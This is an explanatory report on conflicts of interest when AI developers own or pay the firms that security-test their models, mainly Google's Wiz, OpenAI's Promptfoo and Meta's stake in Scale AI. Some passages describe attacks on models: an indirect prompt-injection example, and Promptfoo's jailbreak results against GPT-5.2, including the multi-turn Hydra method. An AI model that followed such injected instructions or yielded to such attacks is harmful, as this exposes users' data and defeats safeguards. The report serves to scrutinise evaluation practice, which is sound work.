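# Conflicts of interest when a model developer's subsidiary evaluates that developer's model in security tests

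## What does it mean for a developer's own subsidiary to test its model?

Model developers, the companies that train and sell large AI models, publish results from computer security tests of those models. Some results come from an in-house team of the developer's own staff, and others come from outside evaluators, who have no ownership tie to the developer. Since 2026, some have also come from owned evaluators, which are security firms or makers of testing tools that belong to the developer.

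Google completed its purchase of the cloud security company Wiz on March 11, 2026 (Google, 2026). It has since cited Wiz's tests when launching new versions of Gemini, its family of AI models. OpenAI announced the same month that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

### Two kinds of security test

A capability test measures how well a model finds, exploits or fixes security flaws in other software. For example, a model viewing a customer's order in an online shop might change the order number in the web address from 1001 to 1002 and get a stranger's order back. If it also records how it did this, it has found a flaw and proved it. Wiz's penetration test works similarly. The model probes live web systems without seeing their source code, and it has to map what an attacker could reach, find weaknesses there and produce evidence that they are real.

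A resistance test measures how well a model withstands attacks on itself. For example, a user might ask a model to summarize her email when one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the tester counts how often it succeeds. The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark for it, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Attacks in that benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and never against its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026).

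A good result helps to sell the model, whether the test measures cybersecurity ability or resistance to attack. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 4 compares the models' cybersecurity scores with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It also advertises Argon as Google's "most resilient model yet" against indirect prompt injection.

The two results mean different things for everyone other than the seller. A model that ignores hidden instructions is safer to use, while one that is better at breaking into websites is more useful to both defenders and attackers. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) cites the technology's "dual-use nature" as the reason Google offers that model only to governments and trusted partners. Argon likewise went first to a chosen set of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical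 software flaws* (2026).

Because the capabilities being tested can be dangerous, a developer does not always want its model to score high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which a model that crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability triggers further safeguards and risk evaluation. A developer near such a threshold, with a launch date to meet, has a reason to prefer a lower score in a safety assessment. The same developer can want a high score for its launch announcement, and Google cited Wiz's Gemini results in launch announcements.

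### Who does what in a test

A security test involves several jobs, and the parties that do them may all have the same owner. Someone must write the tasks, run the model on them, grade the answers, and decide whether to publish the results. Whoever runs the model also chooses how many attempts it gets, whether to switch off its guardrails (the built-in restrictions that make it refuse some requests), and which harness to use (the software that supplies the model with tools, prompts and repeated steps).

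A company that fills every role is open to the criticism that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, made in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Professional assurance has formal names for similar roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, explains that the standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work, and the practitioner. The responsible party may do its own measuring, but its measurement is not final because the practitioner has a separate role.

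The phrase "external benchmark" means only that outsiders wrote the tasks. Several developers report scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real-world software vulnerabilities, but Google ran its own model on it. Popa and Flynn described using CodeMender, Google's code security agent, as the harness and letting it call the model up to five times before submitting a single report. For the rival models in the same chart, they used scores that the rivals had reported themselves, so every developer in the chart had run its own model.

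News coverage tends to blur who ran an evaluation. Help Net Security wrote that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro "in external evaluations", without naming anyone who had run the model. The word "independently" can also be unclear. Google's Big Sleep team "independently built" another of the evaluations that Popa and Flynn reported. The team may well be independent of the people who trained the model, but not of Google, which sells it.

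How a model is run can matter as much as the tasks it is given. Google DeepMind's product page gives two sets of scores on SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark. Gemini 4 Neon scored 39.0% with what the page labels the provider harness and 12.8% with another harness, Mini-SWE. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 8.3% with the provider harness and 11.6% with Mini-SWE. Google deserves some credit for publishing both sets, since a reader who saw only the higher Gemini score would think the gap between the models was much larger.

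Grading also varies in how much judgment it requires. A program can check whether an exploit works. But Google's Chrome team also reported that Carbon was more than ten times better than another lab's model at producing "high-quality fixes", and that comparison depends on who decides which fixes are high quality.

Google has tried to separate some of the roles in model testing. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmarking group MLCommons and others, which would test a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographically sealed environment. Because the developer cannot see these held-out tasks, it cannot have tuned the model to them. A subsidiary can also keep its tasks secret from the public, but the developer owns the company that holds them.

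### First, second and third party

Industrial testing has a settled vocabulary for all this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on the terms used in testing and certification, sorts assessments by who performs them:

- **First-party:** the organization that provides the product does the assessing. The standard's examples extend to the product's designers, owners, investors and promoters.
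- **Second-party:** the assessor has a user's interest in the product. A purchaser is the obvious case, but the standard also puts consumer groups here, and regulators who enforce consumer protection law.
- **Third-party:** the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either. Independence means freedom from the provider's control or authority.

A developer's in-house team is a first-party evaluator. A bank that tries out Gemini before buying it is second-party. An outside evaluator can be third-party if the developer does not control its work.

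The ISO/IEC standard classes work as first-party even when an outside body does it, if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Its example is a consultant who performs a company's internal audits. If the label covers a hired consultant, it can hardly exclude a wholly owned company. Wiz is now part of Google Cloud, and Wiz's *It's Official* describes the firm as "a Google company". It may still look like a third party because it kept its brand after the $32 billion sale, its co-founder still speaks for it in public, and it still serves customers on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, as Computer Weekly's *Wiz founder* reported.

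Google clearly controls Wiz, but it is less clear whether Wiz always acts on Google's behalf, because Wiz also uses these models. It scans public infrastructure with Argon and sells an AI agent that carries out penetration tests. When its engineers compare models to decide which one to build on, they want the true answer, since a poor choice would make their own product worse. This second-party motive is a good reason to take Wiz's private comparisons seriously. That reason is much weaker once a score appears in Google's launch material, where Google uses it to promote the model. The evaluation should then be labeled "first-party", and Wiz is not a third party in either case.

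Some AI assurance frameworks define "third party" less strictly, as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. An evaluator owned by the developer would qualify, and so would Big Sleep. A buyer who reads "third-party tested" would therefore need to ask whether the developer owns the evaluator.

A first-party test can still be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, describes a trade-off between access and credibility. A company can draw on inside access when it makes statements about its own model, but its conflict of interest makes those statements less credible, while outsiders often have the credibility but lack the access. An evaluator the developer owns is in a good position to get access. Google planned to give a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to its internal teams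 as well as to chosen defenders, Help Net Security reported. A firm like Wiz also knows things about attacking websites that the people who train models may not. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for assessors adding expertise or capacity to a developer's own testing, and treats this as a different service from confirming the developer's results. Wiz can supplement Google's testing very well, but it cannot confirm Google's results in the way an outside evaluator could.

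### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

An evaluator owned by the developer is therefore not financially independent of it. Most of the careful thinking about this problem comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to the makers of the drugs they judge. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one.

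In a security test, the primary interest is an accurate result for the people who rely on it. Buyers use the result to choose a model. Regulators and other officials use it to judge what a model could do if misused. Other researchers, including rival developers, copy it into their own comparisons, as Google did with its competitors' CyberGym scores. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers to this group.

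Press reports repeat the developer's numbers and sometimes exaggerate them slightly. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* attributed the benchmark claims to Google but said that Carbon beat other models in cybersecurity "by fairly wide margins". In Google's table, Carbon led the best listed rival by about 12 points on one of the three cybersecurity benchmarks and by about three points on each of the other two.

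The secondary interests are the sale of the model and whatever the subsidiary's staff gain from pleasing the parent company. Neither is disreputable. According to the National Academies text, most secondary interests are legitimate and even desirable within limits, and are objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* also counts avoiding harm as a benefit. A subsidiary that finds its parent's model performing badly and withholds the result has therefore benefited its parent by sparing it a loss.

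By this definition, Wiz has a conflict of interest when it tests Gemini, even if no one gives in to it and every figure Wiz produces is correct. Saying so describes the situation and does not accuse the people involved of wrongdoing.

Bias is a systematic skew in the results. A conflict of interest makes bias more likely, but a careless tester with no stake in the outcome can also cause it by writing tasks that favor one model. Bias does not require dishonesty. The National Academies text cites research suggesting that a secondary interest can influence people without their being aware of it. An engineer who spends a week improving the prompts for the owner's model and an afternoon on the rival's has probably produced a biased comparison. Fraud requires deliberate deception, such as falsifying a score by changing 41 to 51.

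*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) distinguishes conflicts of interest from the interests that everybody has. A conflict of interest pushes results in a consistent direction, and it can be removed, at least in theory. An academic who builds a benchmark wants attention, but a high score or a low one can attract it, so the direction of any bias is unpredictable. An outside evaluator that wants its next contract is a harder case, because the client may well prefer a particular result. A parent company launching a model gains from only one result, and it could remove the conflict by selling the subsidiary or, far more easily, by having somebody else run the test.

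Wiz's engineers could still fairly ask to be judged on their results rather than on who owns Wiz. The National Academies text answers a similar request from doctors by noting that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that many people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it. The second point is weaker for software than for medicine, because an outsider with the same tasks and model can repeat a security test, while nobody can repeat a prescription already taken. But the outsider needs the tasks, and Help Net Security described the vulnerability-discovery results for Argon, including Wiz's, as coming from internal tests.

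## What have Google and Wiz reported about Gemini?

Google announced in March 2025 that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion and completed the purchase in March 2026. Computer Weekly reported that it was Google's largest acquisition to date.

Wiz was still a separate company during the year before the sale closed, but its staff knew that Google would probably own it soon, which gave them some reason to prefer good news about Gemini. Google Cloud now also advertises Google AI Threat Defense, a product that combines Wiz's security expertise with Gemini and other frontier models (the most advanced models available). When Wiz reports a strong result for Gemini, that result helps sell a product that contains Wiz's own work.

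### The AI Cyber Model Arena

Wiz's most detailed public comparison of models is a benchmark of 257 challenges in five categories. According to Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, the challenges reflect problems its researchers face in their daily work. In the zero-day category, an AI agent looks for unknown memory bugs with no hint of where they are. In CVE detection, it reads source code for known kinds of vulnerability (CVE is the public catalog of software flaws). In the API and web categories, it attacks running services. In the cloud category, it exploits configuration mistakes on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

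CVE detection accounts for 176 of the Arena's 257 challenges, according to *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, Wiz's technical report on the results. About two thirds of the Arena thus tests how well a model reads Python, Go and Java code. Web challenges and three other categories make up the remaining 81. The web challenges are the closest to the penetration tests that Google later cited, but they are puzzles built on PHP websites.

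Wiz tested 25 of the 32 possible pairings of four harnesses with eight models. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The models were four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

Each pairing had three attempts at every challenge, and Wiz counted the best one, which can raise scores a lot. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of solving it at least once in three. Wiz justifies counting the best attempt by saying that people who use these tools often retry and act on the best outcome. That is reasonable for the web and cloud challenges, where the agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string. It is less convincing for finding bugs in unfamiliar code, because a real user has no answer key and may not know which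 attempt was best.

The design is otherwise careful. A program scored every answer against known solutions, with no language model acting as judge. Wiz ran the agents in containers without network access so they couldn't look up solutions, and it set no time limit on individual challenges. It also published unflattering results. Thirteen of the 25 pairings scored zero on zero-day discovery, and the same model's score could vary by more than 40 percentage points between harnesses.

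It is not clear whether Wiz launched the Arena before or after Google took ownership. The launch post has no date, but it was online by March 26, 2026, fifteen days after the purchase closed. All eight models came out after March 2025, so Wiz must have already known about the sale when it ran the tests. Wiz didn't mention the sale or Google's ownership in the post, although two of the models and one of the harnesses were Google's. The omission probably did little harm in this case, because Wiz named no winner and its main conclusion was about the importance of harnesses.

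### July 2026: "early feedback" and Atlas

In the earliest well-documented case, Google cited Wiz in support of a particular Gemini model on July 21, 2026, when it introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Popa and Flynn wrote that "early feedback" from Wiz and from security testers at Google Cloud confirmed a significant improvement over the mainline 3.5 Flash model.

They gave no score and didn't describe what the testers did, so the feedback may have come from a benchmark or from a few engineers who tried the model and liked it. The comparison was with Google's own general-purpose model, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between Gemini and a rival.

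The same announcement has much better evidence from other Google teams. Over a fixed number of runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Flash Cyber found 55 unique confirmed issues, compared with 47 for mainline Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. For a separate test on new Chrome code, Popa and Flynn said they showed no Claude model later than Opus 4.6 because more recent rivals refused the tasks due to their guardrails. These are also first-party results, but readers can at least see what Google compared and object to it.

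Wiz reported its own result that month, a 90.9% success rate on the CyberGym benchmark for Atlas, its system that searches source code for vulnerabilities. The result put Atlas first in the benchmark's public ranking. CyberGym contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a written description of the flaw, and must write a test that triggers it.

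Atlas first maps where an attacker's input could enter the program and which dangerous operations that input could reach. Several agents then search for flaws independently. When one finds a candidate, a second agent argues that an attacker could exploit it, a third argues the opposite, and a fourth decides. Finally, Atlas installs the software and runs the triggering input to see whether the attack works.

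Wiz does not name the models that Atlas uses. It says it tests every new model in the Arena and on internal benchmarks, and assigns each stage of the work to whichever model does best at it. Atlas could be using Gemini, Claude, GPT or all of them, so the 90.9% cannot be treated as a Gemini result. People could easily mistake it for one, because a Google company achieved it with advice from Google DeepMind.

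Wiz is more open about its owner in this claim than in any other. It says that it is part of Google Cloud, that the chance to collaborate on AI models was one reason for joining Google, and that it asked DeepMind for input on Atlas. It is equally open that CyberGym tests reproducing a flaw from a description, which is arguably easier than finding an unknown one, and says it knows of no public benchmark that fully measures the harder task.

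As evidence on the harder task, Wiz reports more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including Kubernetes and the Linux kernel. It is withholding the technical details until fixes are available, which is responsible security practice, but outsiders cannot yet verify the total.

### September 2026: higher recall at lower cost

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that Flash Cyber had 7.5 to 9.7% higher recall than "other leading frontier models" on Wiz's internal penetration testing benchmark, at 2.3 to 5.2 times lower cost. Recall is the share of known flaws that a model finds.

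The percentages are ambiguous. If the benchmark contained 200 flaws and a rival found 100 of them, Flash Cyber would have found 115 to 119 if Google meant percentage points, or about 108 to 110 if it meant a relative increase. The ranges presumably reflect comparisons with several rivals, but Google did not name them. Readers cannot tell whether the rival with the best recall was also the most expensive.

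The size of the benchmark matters too, but Google gave neither the number of flaws nor the number of runs. If the benchmark had 100 flaws and each model found about half, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, treating their results as independent, and a lead of 7.5 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 flaws, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same lead would be convincing.

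Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A model can find more of the real flaws by reporting everything that looks suspicious, but somebody then has to check all those reports. Wiz says it optimized Atlas for precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) as well as cost. Google's announcement has no false-alarm figure for Flash Cyber on the Wiz benchmark.

A problem with the cost comparison is that Google sets the price of Gemini. Google did not say whether Wiz calculated the cost from the prices an outside customer would pay, or whether the figure was for a whole test or for each flaw found.

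Still, the claim about cost is plausible. Google also reported a result on CWE-Bench, a vulnerability-fixing benchmark run by an outside company, Collinear. Flash Cyber scored 47.2%, against 47.8% for a leading frontier model, at a significantly lower cost. Google deserves credit for publishing a comparison that its model narrowly lost. The result suggests a small, cheap model can come close to the best ones in security work. It does not support the claim of higher recall, because fixing a known flaw is a different task from finding one in a live website.

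Google did not state in the announcement that it owns Wiz. The claim about Wiz appears in a list of examples of how Google secures its own code, between one from the Chrome security team and one from Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team. An attentive reader could infer from the list that Wiz belongs to Google, but not from the sentence alone if someone repeats it elsewhere. i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near frontier reasoning to a workhorse model* attributed the result to "security firm Wiz".

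### October 2026: Carbon and web penetration tests

Google again cited Wiz among its internal tests of how well Gemini 4 Argon finds vulnerabilities, and then cited it for Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the new model on October 28 as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". The launch included a statement from Wiz, which Help Net Security reported as a finding that Carbon led benchmark tests for web penetration testing.

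This was less informative than the September claim because, as reported, it gave no score and named no rival. "Led" could mean a lead of one flaw or of fifty. Wiz does not appear to have published its own account of the tests. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) linked the tests to a Wiz program called Scan for Good, and noted that nobody could reproduce the result from Google's post alone. Its byline is "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff", so the link to Scan for Good needs confirmation from a better source.

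It is also unclear how Wiz set the guardrails. Google said it switched them off for the three outside cybersecurity benchmarks in the announcement. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, made clear that Google ran those three tests itself. If Wiz also tested Carbon without guardrails, its result describes the model's underlying ability. An ordinary customer might see weaker performance, because the guardrails could make the model refuse to probe a website for flaws.

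Wiz's statements are vague, but vague endorsements are normal in launch material. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 product page includes testimonials from companies that tried the models. One includes a 14% improvement in accuracy for Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro in an evaluation by Box, a document storage company, but doesn't give the number of tasks. Google owns Wiz but not Box, so a reader who treats both companies as satisfied customers will give Wiz's praise too much credit.

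### WebExploitBench

On the same product page, Google DeepMind lists results from a benchmark called WebExploitBench v1.2, which look like the kind of evidence the Carbon claim lacked. Gemini 4 Neon, a later model than Carbon, scored 51.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%. The page gives no score for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Google DeepMind does not say who made WebExploitBench or who ran the models on it, and the benchmark does not appear to have its own public page. There is no published evidence that Wiz built it, although the name suggests attacks on websites, which Wiz also tests. Google's table for Carbon does not include WebExploitBench, so the score cannot replace the missing figures behind the October statement.

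Neon's lead here is 14.2 percentage points. On the other two cybersecurity benchmarks in its table, it leads the best listed rival by only 3.6 and 2.2 points. Google's largest lead in cybersecurity is therefore on the benchmark the public knows least about. Models can differ more on web attacks than on fixing code, which may explain the larger gap, but a buyer should want to know who wrote the tasks before relying on that lead.

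The blank for GPT-6.2 Sol could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's model may have refused the tasks, as other rival models did in Google's Chrome test in July, or Google may not have had a score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a blank too, on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software. CWE-Bench v2 is the only cybersecurity benchmark in the table with scores for all three models.

### What Google and Wiz disclosed

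The table below compares the claims, going by the post or page where each one appeared. For Carbon, it follows Help Net Security's account.

| Claim | Ownership | Number of tasks | Comparators | Harness | Guardrails | Uncertainty | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Model Arena (by March 2026) | Not stated | 257 | Eight named models | Four named | Not stated | Not stated | Scores and run times |
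| Feedback on 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Atlas on CyberGym (July 2026) | Stated | Not stated; CyberGym has 1,507 | Ranking only | Wiz's own, described | Not stated | Not stated | Public benchmark |
| Recall of 3.8 Flash Cyber (September 2026) | Implied by context | Not stated | Unnamed frontier models | Not stated | Not stated | Ranges, but no margin of error | None |
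| Carbon in web penetration tests (October 2026) | "Google's" platform | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Neon on WebExploitBench v1.2 | Maker and tester not named | Not stated | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6.2 Sol blank | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Scores only |

Wiz gave many details about its own benchmark and its own product. The claims that Gemini beats its rivals at penetration testing came through Google's announcements, and they have the least detail. Wiz may well have the missing information. Google could publish it and still keep the tasks secret, for example by stating how many flaws the test websites contain and which models were tested.

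### How the press passed on the Carbon claim

Most outlets that repeated Wiz's statement about Carbon indicated that Wiz is connected to Google. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) was the clearest, describing Wiz as "the cloud security platform Google owns". Help Net Security called it "Google's cloud security platform", and DonanımHaber's *Google, Gemini 4 Carbon modelini duyurdu* used the same description in Turkish. The Culled Criterion called Wiz a Google unit. These descriptions are accurate, but none of the four outlets noted in the sentence about Wiz that Google gains from the result.

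ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) attributed the claim to "Cloud security platform Wiz" without mentioning Wiz's relationship to Google. It also changed the claim. After giving the Chrome team's tenfold figure for fixing flaws, it wrote that Wiz had "noted similar gains" in web penetration testing. A reader would reasonably conclude that Wiz had measured something like a tenfold improvement, but Help Net Security reported Wiz's claim as only that Carbon had come first.

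The Chrome team's claim also became broader when it was reported. Google had compared Carbon with one large model from another lab, which it did not name, as Constantin pointed out. *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model for finding, fixing*, in The Indian Express, described a comparison with "non-Google models" in general.

Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* listed Wiz, along with Accenture, CrowdStrike and Snowflake, among the 650 partners in the Fairwind Program, through which Google gives selected defenders early access to its models. The article did not mention that Google owns Wiz.

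Some reporters warned readers about the figures without discussing Wiz's ownership. The Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that the benchmark scores were Google's own claims and that independent testing had not yet appeared. That warning is probably more useful to a buyer than a description of Wiz as Google's cloud security platform, because it makes clear that nobody outside Google has checked the numbers.

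## How do other developers' ties to their testers compare?

Other developers also have business ties to the people who test their models, and full ownership, as with Google and Wiz, is only one kind of tie.

### Google's in-house teams

Two of Google's own teams tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for its launch in July 2026. Big Sleep, which looks for software vulnerabilities, built a test of whether the model could find critical, well-hidden flaws in complex programs such as Chrome and Apple's Safari. The Chrome team tried the model on the system that scans changes to Chrome's code. Popa and Flynn reported that Flash Cyber did significantly better than the mainline 3.5 Flash model on both.

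Big Sleep is said to have "independently built" its test, but there is no explanation of how independent it was. It probably wrote the tasks without help from the people who trained the model, and it may have kept the tasks from them until training ended. A buyer would most like to know whether Big Sleep could have published a bad score over the launch team's objections. If it could not, the public may see only the good scores.

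The Chrome test used flaws that Google had not disclosed, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet. Gemini may still have had an advantage. Popa and Flynn also wrote that Google's models learn by reading millions of lines of code in projects like Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. A model trained this way could be familiar with the code without having seen the flaws. But the Chrome engineers have good reason to want accurate results, since attackers may exploit any flaw the model misses.

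### OpenAI and Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Promptfoo had 23 employees, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the deal's terms were undisclosed.

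The sale was still subject to closing conditions when it was announced. A week later, on March 16, Promptfoo posted a notice on its project page that it had joined OpenAI. Neither company appears to have announced a closing date, but the sale has almost certainly closed.

OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents. Frontier will test agents automatically and keep records that customers can use for compliance. A bank could then build an agent on an OpenAI model, test it with OpenAI's tool and show the report to its regulator. The bank would have run the test, but OpenAI would have made both the model and the test. Built-in testing is still likely to make agents safer, because many customers would otherwise do little or no testing.

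Owning a testing tool gives a developer less direct power over test results than owning a firm that writes reports. When Wiz tests Gemini, a Google company produces the score. Customers of Promptfoo, OpenAI's testing tool, run their own tests and see the results, which nobody at OpenAI needs to know. OpenAI's influence comes through the tool's default settings, which many customers will never change.

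Those defaults cover most of what matters in a resistance test. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists GPT-5, an OpenAI model, as the default for writing the attacks, and five as the default number of tests for each type of risk. GPT-5 also grades whether the target passed or failed by default, according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*. OpenAI probably did not impose this choice, since GPT-5 was already old at the time of the sale. It is also unclear which way the choice would bias a comparison, because GPT-5 might grade other OpenAI models leniently but might also write attacks that work especially well on them.

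The choice of attacks can change the result enormously. In December 2025, before the sale, Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reported three success rates against the same OpenAI model:

- 4.3% when the harmful requests went to the model directly
- 61.0% when Promptfoo disguised each request in a single message
- 78.5% with a method called Hydra, which builds up to the request over several messages and adapts to the model's replies

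The default settings in July 2026 included direct requests and single-message disguises but left out Hydra, the attack that had worked best on GPT-5.2. Customers who kept the defaults would not have tried it. Hydra may have been left out simply because long conversations cost more to run. Still, an owner could make its models look much safer to thousands of customers by changing one default, without altering any report.

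The owner also decides when the tool gets new attacks and support for new models. If Promptfoo's staff found an attack that worked on GPT, they could reasonably withhold it until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Anthropic and Google would want the same delay for attacks on their models. Promptfoo has kept supporting rivals' models, as its founders promised. According to AppSec Santa, a software security site, Promptfoo added Claude Opus 4.7 in an earlier release than GPT-5.5.

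Before the sale, Promptfoo's own reports, which are separate from its tool, included unflattering results about OpenAI. Promptfoo began testing GPT-5.2 within half an hour of the model's release and made its first critical finding five minutes later. Its *Foundation Model Security Reports* also lists evaluations of models from Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

In April 2026, a month after the announcement, the GPT-5.2 assessment was still the newest post on Promptfoo's page *4 posts tagged with "openai"*. This is very weak evidence that ownership has silenced anyone, especially when a small team is busy joining a large company. But Promptfoo's incentives have changed. When it was an independent company selling security tools, it gained from alarming results, and it ended the GPT-5.2 post by inviting readers to ask for the full report. A similar post today would hurt its owner, while a harsh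 report on Gemini would look like advertising for GPT. The most likely harm to the public is that Promptfoo will publish fewer reports of this kind, rather than false ones.

OpenAI's best defense is that Promptfoo's code remains open under the MIT license, which lets anyone inspect, change and copy it. Promptfoo lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, and hiding a bias in the code would be a foolish risk when a rival's engineers can read it. Customers can also replace the grader with a few lines of configuration, so someone comparing GPT with Claude could have a third company's model grade both.

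This is a good answer for the parts of the tool that run on the customer's computer. But by default, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks and grade the responses, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. Customers can move some of this work to a model of their choice, but the tests for bias and for medical and financial risks need Promptfoo's servers to generate the attacks. Outsiders cannot inspect those servers by reading the public code, and anyone who copied the project would have to build a replacement. Promptfoo does offer large customers a version that runs entirely on their own machines.

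### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI is best known for labeling the data that developers use to train models, but it also publishes leaderboards that rank those models. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a price of $14.3 billion, which valued Scale at over $29 billion, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded the price to $15 billion.

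Meta does not control Scale in the ordinary sense. A Scale spokesperson said that Meta's stake carries no voting power (The American Bazaar, 2025). But Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* cited one unnamed person who said Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang. If that is right, a Meta employee votes Meta's shares, so "no voting power" is a poor description of the arrangement.

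The other shareholders own 51% of Scale and have no general reason to want Meta's models to rank highly. They would bear slightly more than half of the loss if a biased leaderboard ruined Scale's reputation, which gives them a reason to want the rankings to be fair. Readers of Wiz's results don't have this protection. But Scale said that the deal would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta, so Scale's other shareholders also have some reason to keep Meta happy as a customer.

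Scale said it would remain independent, but it does not appear to have since explained how it handles Meta's models on its leaderboards. A short note beside each ranking would be enough to tell readers about Meta's stake in Scale.

Other developers reacted to the deal as Scale's customers. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before pulling back, according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra's explanation is that developers did not want a company partly owned by a rival to handle their unreleased model outputs and plans. This had little to do with the leaderboards, but developers need the same trust in a company that tests their unreleased models. If a developer buys its tester, rivals may stop giving the tester access to their models, which would leave it with fewer to compare.

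### Irregular and Gray Swan

No developer is known to own Irregular or Gray Swan, but both firms earn money from the companies whose models they test. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to examine how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding and annual revenue in the millions.

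A paid evaluator can lose its next contract if it disappoints a client. If a small firm earns $2 million of its $5 million annual income from one developer, a harsh report could cost it 40% of that income, even though the developer owns no part of the firm. The developer can also withhold early access to its next model, which would prevent the firm from testing the model before release.

Publicity is another incentive. Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the documents published with new models. *Partnering with Irregular*, by Sequoia Capital, one of Irregular's lead investors, cites the company's appearances in OpenAI's system cards as a sign of its standing. Gray Swan also advertises such mentions. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, a post announcing $40 million in new funding, Link (2026) counted 11 recent system cards that cited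 the company. The developer writes the card, so it decides whether to give the tester a mention that helps the tester win customers.

Irregular's investors include Assaf Rappaport, the chief executive of Wiz, and CTech reported that he is believed to have invested a significant sum. If he has kept his stake, the head of a Google company has a financial interest in a firm that tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

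Gray Swan, which is paid to test OpenAI's models, has a closer tie of this kind. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as the OpenAI Foundation confirmed in September 2026. That committee can halt OpenAI's releases, according to Fortune (2025). The same expertise qualifies Kolter for both jobs, but readers of Gray Swan's results should know that he holds both.

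Gray Swan also has an incentive to find weaknesses in developers' models. It sells Cygnal, a product that blocks attacks on AI models while they are in use, and companies have more reason to buy it if models look vulnerable. The direction of any bias is therefore harder to predict for Gray Swan than for Wiz.

Gray Swan has also separated its public work from its paid work. On December 1, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. The company said that it funds these evaluations itself, unlike its private work for developers, and that it has full editorial control and a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models in the comparison.

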